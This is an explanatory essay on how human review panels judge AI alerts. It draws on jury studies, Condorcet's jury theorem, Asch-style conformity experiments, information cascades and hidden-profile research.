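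A 1978 experiment by Kaplan and Miller is one of the clearest cases of a group reducing bias. Mock jurors judged an attempted manslaughter case in which either the defence lawyer or the prosecutor behaved obnoxiously. Before deliberating, jurors thought the defendant guiltier when his own lawyer was the obnoxious one. After they had talked for ten minutes in juries of 12, that effect was gone. Kaplan and Miller argued that discussion had turned the jurors' attention to the evidence. Kerr and colleagues suggest that a majority scheme could explain the result without any help from the discussion. Such a scheme shrinks a bias when most jurors already lean heavily one way, as they did here because the experimenters had deliberately made the evidence either strong or weak.

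Both explanations fit the results, and under both, clear evidence helps. A panel should be best at rejecting a false alert when the file plainly shows that it is false, and worst when reviewers are divided and the machine's answer is enough to move most of them to one side.

### First ballots and the pull toward acquittal

Most of what researchers know about how divided groups reach a verdict comes from criminal juries. The classic study is Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's *The American Jury* (1966). According to Kerr and colleagues' summary of this and later research, a side that starts with two-thirds of the jurors nearly always prevails. *Explaining Jury Verdicts* (Devine, Olafson and colleagues, 2004) describes the same pattern in laboratory research, and adds that juries without so strong a majority generally acquit or fail to reach a verdict.

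If the first vote nearly always decides the verdict, much of a jury's work is over before it begins to deliberate. However, *A Jury of One* notes that in a minority of trials the jury acquits although most of its members first favoured conviction. The first vote and the verdict could also match because strong evidence persuades most jurors at the start and the rest after discussion, so a match does not show that the minority gave in to the majority.

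The exceptions tend to favour acquittal. MacCoun and Kerr's 1988 review of experiments found that a mock jury that starts out evenly divided is about four times as likely to acquit as to convict. They attribute this to the legal rules that protect defendants. A juror who favours acquittal only has to raise a reasonable doubt, while a juror who favours conviction has to remove every such doubt.

Some later studies of real juries found no such asymmetry, or found one that favoured conviction. Kerr and MacCoun (2012), in *Is the Leniency Asymmetry Really Dead?*, argue that the way those studies coded their data tended to hide the pull toward acquittal. When they corrected the coding in three of the studies, it reappeared, though weaker than in mock juries. They suggest that the evidence in real trials tends to be more one-sided than in the cases experimenters choose, so the asymmetry affects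 fewer verdicts. Kerr and MacCoun were defending their own earlier finding, so an independent re-analysis would be more convincing, but the evidence still best supports a modest pull toward acquittal.

How a jury deliberates may also matter. In 1983, Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington distinguished two styles of deliberation. In verdict-driven deliberation, jurors state their preferred verdicts early and then defend them. In evidence-driven deliberation, they first go through the evidence together and try to agree on what happened. Some of the chats about COMPAS were verdict-driven from the first message. An alert makes it easy for a panel to deliberate this way, because it presents a verdict before anyone has discussed the evidence.

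The voting rule probably affects the style of deliberation. Under majority rule, the larger side can stop listening as soon as it has enough votes. Under a unanimity rule, it must either persuade the remaining members or wear them down. Unanimity therefore gives a reviewer who has noticed something wrong more time to explain it, but also puts more pressure on that reviewer to give way.

### Which verdict is the default for an alert?

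Jurors have a legal rule for which way to lean when they are unsure. A panel judging an alert often has no such rule, and its default can come from several sources.

If a face match could lead to an arrest, a sensible default, similar to the presumption of innocence, is to reject the match unless the evidence for it is strong. If an alert concerns a possible blood clot, doing nothing may be the more dangerous mistake, so an uncertain panel might reasonably confirm the alert. A panel might also never discuss which default to use and let the machine's answer stand.

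In the reoffending experiment, agreeing with the machine sometimes favoured the defendant, since COMPAS predicted that some people would not reoffend. An alert, however, always recommends action, so every tie that a panel settles in the machine's favour confirms the alert.

The earlier example of a machine that raises 100 alerts, 90 true and 10 false, shows how much the default can matter. Suppose three reviewers vote independently and without discussion, and each confirms 90% of the true alerts and 60% of the false ones.

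| Rule | True alerts confirmed (of 90) | False alerts rejected (of 10) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 81.0 | 4.0 | 85.0 |
| Majority of three | 87.5 | 3.5 | 91.0 |
| Alert stands unless all three reject it | 89.9 | 0.6 | 90.5 |
| Alert falls unless all three confirm it | 65.6 | 7.8 | 73.4 |

The majority panel makes six more correct decisions than a lone reviewer, yet it catches fewer of the machine's mistakes.

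The rules in the last two rows both require unanimity but put the burden of proof on opposite sides. Requiring all three to agree before rejecting an alert gets nearly as many decisions right as majority rule but catches almost no false alerts. Requiring all three to agree before confirming an alert catches nearly eight in ten false alerts but also rejects 24 true ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on the harm each mistake does. It would be terrible for blood clot alerts and might be tolerable for alerts that could lead to arrests.

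Real panels talk before they decide, so their results would not match these figures exactly. Members who start in the minority sometimes give way, which moves the results of a panel that must be unanimous closer to the majority row. Juries can also fail to agree, and a court can then order a new trial. Somebody has to decide in advance what happens to an alert when the panel can't agree, and that decision may settle more cases than the voting rule does.

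A default written into the rules may also be weaker than it looks. *Emergence of Extralegal Bias During Jury Deliberation* (MacCoun, 1990) reports an experiment with four-person mock juries in which deliberation shifted opinion toward acquittal when the defendant was physically attractive but not when he was unattractive. All four of the evenly split juries with an attractive defendant acquitted, compared with three of the ten with an unattractive one. Kerr and colleagues found a similar pattern in a study of pretrial publicity. Evenly split juries that saw less emotional coverage produced two acquittals, no convictions and nine deadlocks, while those that saw highly emotional coverage produced four acquittals, six convictions and eight deadlocks.

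These numbers are far too small to be conclusive. If the pattern is real, jurors give the benefit of the doubt more readily to some defendants than to others, for reasons they are legally required to ignore. Similarly, a bright orange alert with a heat map could plausibly make reviewers less likely to follow a rule to reject doubtful alerts, though the jury experiments did not involve machines.

### Condorcet's theorem and its weak point

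In 1785, the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet made the best-known argument for letting groups decide. He considered a choice between two answers, one of them correct, and assumed that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. Under those conditions, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

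The calculation is the same as for a shared lean, except that *p* is now each voter's chance of being correct. *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Estlund, 1994) gives the example of three voters who are each right two times in three. Their majority is right in 20 cases out of 27, or 74%. Even if each voter is right only 51% of the time, the majority is right 62% of the time in a group of 250 and 98% of the time in a group of 10,000.

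The theorem fails for alerts if reviewers are usually right overall but usually wrong about the machine's mistakes. The reviewers in the table above each get 85 of the 100 alerts right, which seems to satisfy Condorcet's condition, but they reject only 40% of the false ones. If the panel grows from three to seven, it gets about 93 decisions right but catches only 2.9 of the ten false alerts. Beyond seven members, its accuracy starts to fall. Although each member alone rejects 13 alerts in every 100, a very large panel would confirm them all and be right 90% of the time, the same as the machine.

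The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes if they have seen the same misleading evidence. A secret ballot stops them from copying each other but doesn't correct the evidence. Once the theorem accounts for shared evidence, a large group is only as reliable as that evidence. If the evidence points the wrong way in one case out of ten, adding voters can't bring the error rate below one in ten, and it makes the group more likely to be wrong in those cases.

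### Many voters, one machine

An AI alert is a particularly strong kind of shared evidence because it comes with an answer. In 1989, Philip Boland, Frank Proschan and Y. L. Tong described a model that fits this situation well, in which an "opinion leader" announces an answer and each voter either copies it, with some fixed probability, or uses their own judgment.

Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues (2024), in *To Lead or to be Led*, calculate how much copying a large group can withstand. Suppose there are two possible answers, the opinion leader is a machine, and each reviewer is right 70% of the time when judging alone. When the machine is wrong, only reviewers who don't copy it can be right. If each reviewer copies it in a share *c* of cases, each has a (1 − *c*) × 0.7 chance of catching its mistake. The limit is a *c* of about 0.29, above which that chance falls below one half.

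Adding reviewers helps the panel catch more of the machine's mistakes below that limit but fewer above it, where a large enough panel will repeat whatever the machine recommends. Three reviewers who never copied the machine would catch 78% of its errors by majority vote, compared with 70% for one reviewer. If reviewers copied it half the time, one would catch 35% and a majority vote of three would catch 28%.

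So a panel can lose its advantage even though its members think for themselves most of the time. Reviewers who are right 90% of the time unaided could copy the machine in up to 44% of cases before the majority became more likely to repeat the machine's mistakes than to correct them, but the limit falls to 9% for reviewers who are right 55% of the time. These figures assume that the reviewers' own judgments are independent, which is optimistic because they read the same file. If their own errors also tend to coincide, even a large panel that rarely copies the machine will miss some of the machine's mistakes.

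Estlund's paper shows, however, that deferring to a leader can make a group more accurate. If two voters always follow the same fallible leader, they always agree, and the second adds nothing. But if they follow a better-informed leader only some of the time, each can become more accurate while their chances of being right remain independent overall, the only kind of independence Condorcet's theorem requires. In his example, the leader is right 80% of the time and each voter 60%, up from 55% with less deference. The two voters are both right 36% of the time, as often as two independent voters would be.

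This is a fair defence of listening to a good machine and a warning against treating all deference as a failure, but it is less reassuring about catching the machine's mistakes. In Estlund's example the leader is wrong 20% of the time. In half of those cases both voters are right, and in the other half both are wrong, so the second voter adds nothing when a second opinion would be useful. The votes are still independent across all cases, but only because the voters disagree unusually often when the leader is right.

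That result is extreme partly because of the numbers Estlund chose. But it shows that testing whether reviewers' errors are independent across all alerts is not enough. An organisation would also need to look at the false alerts separately and check whether different reviewers catch different ones.

### When one member can prove the answer

A panel escapes this arithmetic if one person who has the right answer can convince the rest. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin found that this is what happens on mathematical problems and others like them. He and Alan Ellis set out four conditions under which an answer is demonstrable:

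1. The members share a way of judging answers, such as the rules of arithmetic.
2. They have enough information to find the right answer.
3. Those who have not found it can recognise it when someone presents it.
4. Whoever has found it has the ability, the motivation and the time to explain it.

When all four conditions hold, a single correct member is enough, a pattern researchers call "truth wins". When they hold less fully, the correct member usually needs at least one ally, which is known as "truth-supported wins". Suppose five reviewers each have an independent 40% chance of spotting that an alert is false. The panel would reject the alert 32% of the time under majority rule, 66% of the time if a correct reviewer needed one ally, and 92% of the time if one correct reviewer were enough.

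The three experiments on groups and machines differ in which of these conditions they meet. Predicting reoffending fails the second condition, a logic puzzle can meet all four, and the flight simulator task may have failed only the fourth, because the co-pilots were busy with arithmetic.

Alerts also vary in how easily a reviewer can prove them false. A reviewer can show colleagues that a face match is false if the suspect was in prison on the day of the crime. It is much harder to prove that a faint shadow on a scan is harmless, and there may be no way to prove whether a post is hateful or merely rude. A panel could therefore be good at catching one sort of false alert and poor at catching another, even with the same members and the same software.

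Kerr and colleagues stress that a "demonstrable" answer wins when the group accepts the argument for it, and people can share a mistaken idea of what counts as a good argument. They describe an experiment by Scott Tindale and colleagues in which groups of four judged probabilities. Many people wrongly think that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. When three members of a group had avoided this error on their own and one had made it, the group still made it 58% of the time. With two on each side, the group made it 69% of the time. The wrong answer could beat a correct majority because it was easier to defend.

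An alert might gain the same advantage if panel members believe that the software can see things people cannot. Nobody on the panel could then rebut the claim that the model picked up something they missed, and a reviewer who confirms the alert would need fewer allies than one who rejects it. Even a panel whose members mostly doubt an alert could then confirm it. This is an inference from groups that had no machine to consult, but it would be easy to test by recording members' first answers and checking whether a minority that sides with the machine wins more often than an equally large minority that opposes it.

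## Conformity among reviewers who hear each other's answers

The voting calculations assume that each member's opinion is settled before the vote. But when panel members speak in turn, the second has heard the first, and the third has heard both. In the earlier example of three radiologists, the third thought a dark patch was a flaw in the image, but confirmed the alert after two colleagues called the patch a clot.

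In 1955 the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two reasons people conform. Informational influence means adopting other people's answers because they seem to be evidence of the truth. For example, a radiologist who thinks a patch on a scan is a flaw in the image might change her mind because two trained colleagues are unlikely to make the same mistake. Normative influence means going along with others to avoid the social consequences of disagreeing. The radiologist still believes the patch is a flaw, but doesn't want to hold up the meeting or look difficult. Software can supply evidence, but reviewers don't have to face its disapproval, so its effect on a panel depends on which influence is stronger.

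### Asch's line experiments

Solomon Asch designed the classic test of conformity in the early 1950s, using a task that people could easily do alone. *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956) reports the results for 123 male students at three American colleges. Each student joined a group of seven to nine people in a classroom, looked at a line on one card, and said aloud which of three lines on another card matched it. Everyone else in the group was working for the experimenter. On 12 of the 18 comparisons, they all chose the same wrong line, which differed from the right one by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. The real participant sat second to last, so he heard all but one of the others answer first.

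Participants answered incorrectly on 36.8% of those 12 comparisons. A control group of 37 students, who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, answered incorrectly on 0.7%. About a quarter of the participants under pressure never gave a wrong answer, and about a quarter gave eight or more. Error rates on individual comparisons ranged from 17% to 54%.

The group put no open pressure on participants, because Asch had told its members not to look at the participant or act surprised at his answers. Knowing the others personally made no clear difference to the error rate. It was 33% at the college where participants most often sat with friends and acquaintances, compared with 43% and 39% at the other two, but these differences could be due to chance.

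The later papers *Manufacturing Pessimism* and *Rethinking conformity and imitation* argue that textbooks draw too gloomy a lesson from these figures, because participants resisted a unanimous group about two-thirds of the time. That is a fair point about human independence, but someone who makes almost no errors alone and goes wrong in a third of cases in a group is a poor safeguard on a review panel.

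The effect has held up in later studies. Rod Bond and Peter Smith's 1996 meta-analysis found an average error rate of 25% across 44 close replications, as Franzen and Mader report in *The power of social influence* (2023). Franzen and Mader also ran their own replication with 210 people recruited on the University of Bern campus, each seated with five confederates. The error rate was 33%, and it fell to 25% among participants who earned a Swiss franc for every correct answer.

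Franzen and Mader then asked five political questions, such as whether trade unions should have more power. On average, the share of participants who answered yes was 38 percentage points higher when the group had said yes than when it had said no. People therefore conform on political opinions as well as on comparisons of line length, and they may conform just as strongly on questions with no provable answer, such as whether a post is hateful.

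### Allies, secrecy and money

Asch also tried giving the participant an ally who answered correctly. According to *Rethinking conformity and imitation*, participants then disagreed with the majority 95% of the time. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes a variant in which the ally later joined the majority, and the error rate rose again to 28.5%. A reviewer who objects to an alert and then gives way may leave a doubtful colleague under almost as much pressure to agree as if nobody had objected.

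Participants with one ally still heard six or seven people give the wrong answer, but their errors nearly disappeared. This suggests that they had mostly feared standing alone. But an ally also provides evidence, because a person who has begun to doubt their own eyesight learns that someone else sees the same thing.

On a panel of three, a reviewer who rejects an alert gains both support and a majority from a single ally, unless the two count the machine as a fourth vote and see the panel as evenly split. The influence of a small but committed minority in a larger group is a separate question.

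Deutsch and Gerard predicted that normative influence, which works through fear of disapproval, would weaken when nobody could tell who had given which answer. Secrecy does much less to reduce informational influence, because a person who votes in private has still heard what the others think. Franzen and Mader describe a 1955 study in which Richard Crutchfield asked people whether a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened. Only 19% of those who answered alone agreed, compared with 58% of those who believed that others had agreed, even though the answers were anonymous. The groups were small, with 40 and 50 people, but the gap is large. A secret ballot after a discussion therefore protects less against conformity than having members judge separately before they hear each other's answers.

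Paying people to be right doesn't always reduce conformity. In a 1996 experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, each participant judged eyewitness identification tasks alongside two confederates who gave the same wrong answer. The setup is unusually close to a three-person panel checking a face match. Without money at stake, participants conformed about as often as participants in Asch's experiments. A cash prize for accuracy cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard.

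This is probably because people who care about being right trust their own eyes when they can see clearly and trust other people when they can't. The experiment had only 90 participants across four conditions, so the result needs support from other studies. Bhanot and Williamson provide some. They asked 391 people trivia questions online and showed them the most popular answer to each. Participants chose that answer more often when they were paid for correct answers. Nobody was in the room to disapprove, so this was probably informational influence. Telling reviewers how much accuracy matters could therefore make them more independent on easy alerts and less independent on hard ones.

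The effect of conformity on a verdict depends on which reviewer conforms. Under majority rule, once two of three reviewers have confirmed an alert aloud, the third cannot change the outcome. Conforming then only hides a doubt that might have prompted someone to look at the case again. The second reviewer's answer matters more, because if the first confirms the alert and the second does so despite a doubt, the panel has its majority before the third speaks. The second reviewer answers after seeing the machine's alert and hearing one colleague confirm it, a combination that none of these experiments tested.

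### When the first voice is a machine

Researchers have repeated Asch's experiment with robots in place of the confederates, with mixed results. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) contrasts Brandstetter and colleagues, who found no significant conformity to robots, with Salomons and colleagues, who did find it. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports that, across the wider research, people conform less to robots than to other people on simple perceptual tasks, but informational conformity to robots grows stronger on uncertain tasks, such as judging emotions. This would make sense if people conform to a machine mostly because they think it has useful information, since they can compare two lines without help.

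In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine influence. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, most of them variations on whether to sacrifice one life to save several. A control group answered without outside influence. In a second group, each participant joined a video call with six confederates and heard four of them answer first. The other two groups first heard a synthetic voice give either an answer alone or an answer with a reason of one or two sentences. Participants believed the voice came from an autonomous AI, but an experimenter was playing recordings. On 12 of the dilemmas, the confederates or the voice chose answers that most people would reject.

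The researchers scored conformity on an index where lower numbers mean more conformity. The average was 1.12 with a unanimous human group, 1.23 with a single AI that gave a short argument for its answer, and 1.56 with an AI that gave only answers. The AI that gave reasons influenced participants almost as much as the human group did, and much more than the AI that gave only answers.

If the same holds for alerts, an orange box may have less influence than a box with a plausible sentence beside it. But moral dilemmas have no agreed answers, so the experiment can't show whether an explanation makes people accept mistakes. It also compared several people who gave only answers with one machine that gave reasons, which changed two things at once.

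Colleagues can add the social pressure that a machine lacks. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) describes a 1990 Asch-style experiment in which public conformity was 58% when the majority belonged to the participant's own group and 8% when it belonged to another. Reviewers probably see software as more of an outsider than they see a fellow reviewer. But once a colleague has adopted the machine's answer, anyone who rejects the alert is also disagreeing with that colleague. The answer also appears to come from two sources, even if the colleague simply copied the machine.

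Some of the chats about COMPAS began with a member announcing agreement with the machine before anyone had discussed the defendant. Watching a machine persuade someone may also have an effect of its own. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* mentions an experiment in which people's liking for a topic changed more when they saw a robot persuade another agent than when the robot addressed them directly. That situation is very different from watching a trusted colleague accept an alert. Researchers could test the idea by having a confederate either repeat the answer as the machine's or give the same answer without mentioning the machine.

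### Several AIs advising one person

Tsuchiya and Baba studied the related question of how a panel of AIs affects one person, and did not test human panels. They asked 348 online workers in Japan to make 50 predictions each about whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, would reoffend, or would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants gave a first answer, received advice from one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each AI was a simple prediction model that was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and GPT-4o turned the main factors behind its prediction into a short explanation.

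People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on income and dating, but not on reoffending. Five AIs gave no further benefit. Whether the AIs agreed mattered more than how many there were. The table covers cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the one most of the three AIs gave.

| | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up a right answer when all three AIs were wrong | 79% | 58% | 68% |
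| Gave up a right answer when two of the three were wrong | 40% | 25% | 35% |
| Adopted the right answer when all three AIs were right | 90% | 54% | 59% |
| Adopted the right answer when two of the three were right | 46% | 31% | 37% |

Unanimous AIs were much more persuasive, whether they were right or wrong. Following them more was partly sensible, because they were also right more often, but people didn't get better at noticing when the AIs were wrong. On reoffending and dating, unanimity raised the rate at which people gave up right answers by 33 percentage points, and the rate at which they adopted right ones by only 22 or 23.

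In panels of five, a single dissenting AI made people less willing to switch to the majority's answer. The switching rate fell from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task, while a smaller drop on the income task could be due to chance. This looks like Asch's ally effect, except that Asch's ally was right, whereas the dissenting AI was usually wrong because the majority was usually right. On the reoffending task, dissent also cut the rate at which people adopted correct advice from 68% to 35%. It did not reliably reduce how often they gave up right answers on any of the three tasks, so there is little sign that dissent helped people tell good advice from bad.

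When the AIs split three to two, accuracy did not improve after the advice, and people became less confident on the income and reoffending tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba conclude that wide disagreement confused participants, and some participants said so. But their reluctance to switch may instead have been reasonable, because if five advisers are equally accurate and independent, a three-to-two split is worth no more than one adviser's opinion.

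The influence seems to have been mostly informational, meaning that participants treated agreement among the AIs as evidence. When asked whether the AI felt pushy or pressured them, they gave average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational tone did not make people follow them more. A few participants described social pressure, and one wrote of a majority of AIs, "I felt I had to go along." In this experiment, agreement among the AIs was weaker evidence than it looked, because all the models were trained on the same data and could share the same mistakes.

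### How a panel can agree against all its evidence

Even reviewers who feel no pressure and weigh the evidence perfectly can produce a bad verdict together. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this can happen through an information cascade, in which people who have seen others' choices do best to copy them, whatever their own evidence suggests. Their choices then reveal nothing about that evidence. Abhijit Banerjee independently developed a similar theory at about the same time. A later survey, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), gives the example of patients who turn down a good donor kidney because patients ahead of them in the queue turned it down.

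An AI alert can start a cascade immediately. Suppose half of the cases the machine examines are real problems, and the machine is right 80% of the time. Three reviewers each have private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time, independently of the others' evidence and of the machine's errors. They announce their verdicts in turn without giving reasons, and they want only to be right.

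The machine raises an alert, but the first reviewer's evidence suggests that it is false. The machine's accuracy alone makes the odds 4 to 1 that the alert is true. Contrary evidence that is right 70% of the time multiplies those odds by 3/7:

4 × 3/7 = 12/7, or a 63% chance that the alert is true

The first reviewer should therefore confirm it. A reviewer whose evidence supported the alert would confirm it too, so the second reviewer learns nothing from the first one's verdict. If the second also has contrary evidence, the same calculation gives 63%, and the second reviewer confirms, as does the third.

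Now suppose that all three had contrary evidence and put it together:

4 × (3/7)³ = 108/343, or about a 24% chance that the alert is true

The panel has unanimously confirmed an alert that is probably false given its members' own evidence, even though none of them made a mistake in reasoning. The table shows how often this would happen in 100 alerts.

| Reviewers with contrary evidence | Alerts (of 100) | Chance the alert is true | Verdict if they speak in turn | Verdict if they pool their evidence |
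|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28 | 98% | Confirm | Confirm |
| 1 | 39 | 90% | Confirm | Confirm |
| 2 | 24 | 63% | Confirm | Confirm |
| 3 | 9 | 24% | Confirm | Reject |

When reviewers speak in turn, the panel confirms every alert and is right 80% of the time, the same as the machine. If the reviewers pooled their evidence instead, they would catch about seven of the machine's 20 mistakes per 100 alerts and wrongly reject about two true alerts, raising accuracy to nearly 85%. They would still miss most of the machine's mistakes, because three weak pieces of evidence outweigh a good machine only when all three contradict it.

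The panel would have confirmed the alert whatever its members had seen, so their unanimity adds no evidence, and the chance that the alert is true is still 80%. Treating the machine and the three reviewers as four independent opinions would wrongly raise it to 98%.

Assuming even prior odds simplifies the arithmetic, but the problem also arises without that assumption. If 90% of the alerts in a queue are true, one reviewer with contrary evidence of the same quality would still put the chance that the alert is true at 79%, and should confirm it. Three such reviewers who pooled their evidence would put the chance at 41%, and should reject the alert.

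In the even-odds example, reviewers will follow the machine against their own evidence whenever it is even slightly more accurate than they are. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that later decision-makers can therefore be better off if the first is slightly less accurate than they are. If the machine were right 71% of the time, all three reviewers would copy it and be just as accurate. If it were right 69% of the time, the first reviewer would rely on private evidence, so the others could learn from that verdict, and a majority would be right about 78% of the time.

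Removing the machine would not prevent cascades. Without it, a long line of such reviewers would end up copying the first few and settle on the wrong answer about 25% of the time. If a cascade will form anyway, it may be better to start it with a machine that is wrong only 20% of the time.

### How easily cascades break

The model's most obvious weakness is that it omits the reasons real reviewers can give. "I'd reject this" conveys much less than "the patch continues past the edge of the vessel". The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues contrasts a setting where people see only each other's choices with one where they also see the evidence. In the second setting, evidence keeps accumulating, and a long enough line of people will settle on the right answer. A panel that exchanges evidence can avoid settling on a wrong answer in the same way, but only if its members mention evidence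 against their own verdicts. The first reviewer in the example has just voted to confirm and has little reason to mention the doubt.

The example also gives all the reviewers equally good evidence, but in practice one of them may have noticed something decisive. A reviewer whose contrary evidence is right 95% of the time would put the chance that the alert is true at 17% and reject it. Colleagues who understood how strong that evidence must have been would then have good reason to reconsider. For this reason, the 1992 paper suggests that it may be best for the least well-informed people to decide first, although a panel that begins with an alert often reverses that order.

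Cascades are also fragile. They rest on so little information that a small piece of new evidence can undo one, however many people have joined it. Suppose the file in the example contained a test result, visible to everyone, that went against the alert and was right 70% of the time. A first reviewer whose private evidence also went against the alert would then put the chance that the alert is true at 42% and reject it.

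Cascades form in laboratory experiments. In *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (Anderson and Holt, 1997), participants drew privately from one of two hidden urns, then took turns predicting which urn it was, and were paid if they were right. When the early predictions matched, later participants usually followed them, as the theory predicts.

Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues note in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that people in Anderson and Holt's experiment whose own draw contradicted a cascade went against it more than 25% of the time. If three reviewers with contrary evidence each went against the alert 25% of the time, they would still confirm it unanimously in about 42% of such cases.

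Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than careful updating on everyone's evidence. Following this rule can make an individual somewhat less accurate, but it helps the group because each answer still reveals what that person saw. Training reviewers to defer whenever the machine is more likely to be right could remove this accidental protection. Professional experience doesn't guarantee independence. The 2021 survey cites experiments in which financial professionals at the Chicago Board of Trade followed other people's wrong choices instead of their own evidence.

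Goeree and colleagues ran much longer sequences, with 20 or 40 people deciding in turn. Cascades broke in 297 of 322 sequences, and 84% of the people who broke them had contrary evidence. When a cascade on one answer was followed by a cascade on the other, the switch was more often from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

This is encouraging for large groups that revisit a question many times, but a panel of three usually finishes before a fourth opinion could correct a mistake. The participants also knew exactly what they had drawn from the urn, whereas a radiologist who sees the heat map before studying the scan may never form the contrary impression needed to break the cascade.

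## Why panels discuss what everyone already knows

Reviewers in a cascade go wrong because they hear each other's verdicts without the evidence behind them. Letting them talk freely may not bring out that evidence, because groups tend to discuss facts that every member already has and often leave out facts that only one member knows. These omissions do the most damage in a hidden profile, a problem whose right answer appears only when members pool facts that each holds alone.

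Suppose software matches a shoplifter on camera to a man in a police database, and three reviewers adjudicate the alert. All three see a high similarity score and a home address two streets from the shop. Each reviewer also knows something the others don't. One remembers from an earlier case that the man has a brother who looks like him. Another has phoned the shop and learned that the thief was unusually tall, which the man is not. The third knows that this camera has produced several false matches since the spring.

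If all five facts carry equal weight, each reviewer alone has two reasons to confirm the match and one to reject it. Together they have three reasons to reject it and two to confirm it, but they will learn this only if they tell each other what they know.

### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, showed how often groups fail to do this. They asked groups of four university students to choose between three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A was the best, with eight positive facts and four negative ones, while B and C had four of each. (Neutral facts made up the rest.)

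In some groups, every member read all the facts. In others, each member read all four negative facts about A but only two of the eight positive ones, and each received a different two. One version also gave every member all four positive facts about B and just one of the four negative ones. The researchers warned everyone that their colleagues might have information they lacked.

Groups chose A 83% of the time when all members had read everything, but only 18% of the time when the facts were divided among them. In the version that favoured B, support for B rose from 61% of members before the discussion to 75% afterwards, while support for A fell from 25% to 20%. Seven groups with divided facts chose A, but each had started with at least two members who preferred it.

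The result has held up well. In *Group Decision-Making under Conditions of Distributed Knowledge*, Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2007) report that groups without special help usually solve at most 30% of hidden profiles. The studies they reviewed covered medical diagnosis and criminal investigation, among other tasks, and some tested experienced practitioners.

Experimenters design these problems so that the shared facts suggest the wrong answer. In a real queue where most alerts are true, the shared facts usually suggest the right one, so a panel that ignored its members' private knowledge would usually be right. Its mistakes would mainly be on false alerts that look convincing from the shared facts alone.

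### Why shared facts come up more often

Part of the explanation is simple probability. A fact that three people know has three chances of coming up, while a fact that one person knows has only one. If *n* members know a fact, and each has an independent probability *p* of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this formula to a panel of three.

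| Chance that a member mentions a known fact | A fact all three know comes up | A fact only one knows comes up | Three such private facts all come up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 30% | 3% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% | 13% |
| 80% | 99% | 80% | 51% |

In the shoplifting example, members who mention half of what they know would bring up all three doubts in only one discussion out of eight. Even if they mentioned 80%, they would leave out at least one doubt about half the time.

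Real discussions favor shared facts less than the formula predicts. In an experiment with three-person groups, reported in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), members mentioned 55% of the facts that only one of them knew. From that rate, the formula predicts that 91% of the shared facts would come up, but only 79% did. The formula probably overstates the gap because it assumes that members decide independently what to mention, when a fact that one person finds too dull to mention will often seem dull to the others too.

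The software is designed to show the machine's recommendation to every reviewer, which makes it shared information. The recommendation has the advantage of being known to everyone before the discussion starts, and it is often the reason for the meeting.

Once someone has mentioned a fact, the group also returns to it more often if it is shared than if it is private. In the experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, members repeated each shared fact that came up 2.22 times on average, compared with 1.78 times for private facts. *The Collective Preference for Shared Information* suggests that one reason is that people rate each other as more capable when they talk about things they both know. Leaders and recognised experts have less need to impress anyone, and they raise more private facts. A junior reviewer with a lone doubt may therefore be less likely than a senior one to mention it.

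Repeating shared facts may do little harm in itself, as long as the private ones also come up. *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod of 65 hidden-profile studies. Better decisions had a correlation of 0.56 with how many of their private facts groups covered, but only 0.25 with how much the discussion focused on private facts rather than shared ones.

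Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, likewise found that only the amount of private information discussed affected the quality of decisions. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, also attributed the damage to groups pooling too little information overall, not to their preference for shared facts. Ending a discussion early makes this worse, because groups tend to use up the shared facts first. Brodbeck and colleagues point out that the longer a discussion lasts, the more likely the next new fact is to be private.

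### Facts that contradict a first impression

Mentioning a fact doesn't guarantee that anyone will take it seriously. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt tested this in 2003 with people working alone instead of in groups. *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* (Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2010) describes their method. Each participant read part of the information, which favoured the wrong option, and formed a preference. Participants then read the transcript of an invented discussion in which the speakers exchanged all the facts but reached no decision. Finally, they rated each fact and made their own choice.

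Few of them found the right answer, even though they now had all the information they needed. They rated facts that supported their first preference as better evidence than facts that contradicted it, and this bias partly explained why they kept that preference. People may examine a contradictory fact more closely, and so find more faults in it, even if they have no wish to avoid the truth. A reviewer who has decided to confirm the shoplifting match might object that brothers seldom look that much alike, without asking how reliable the similarity score is.

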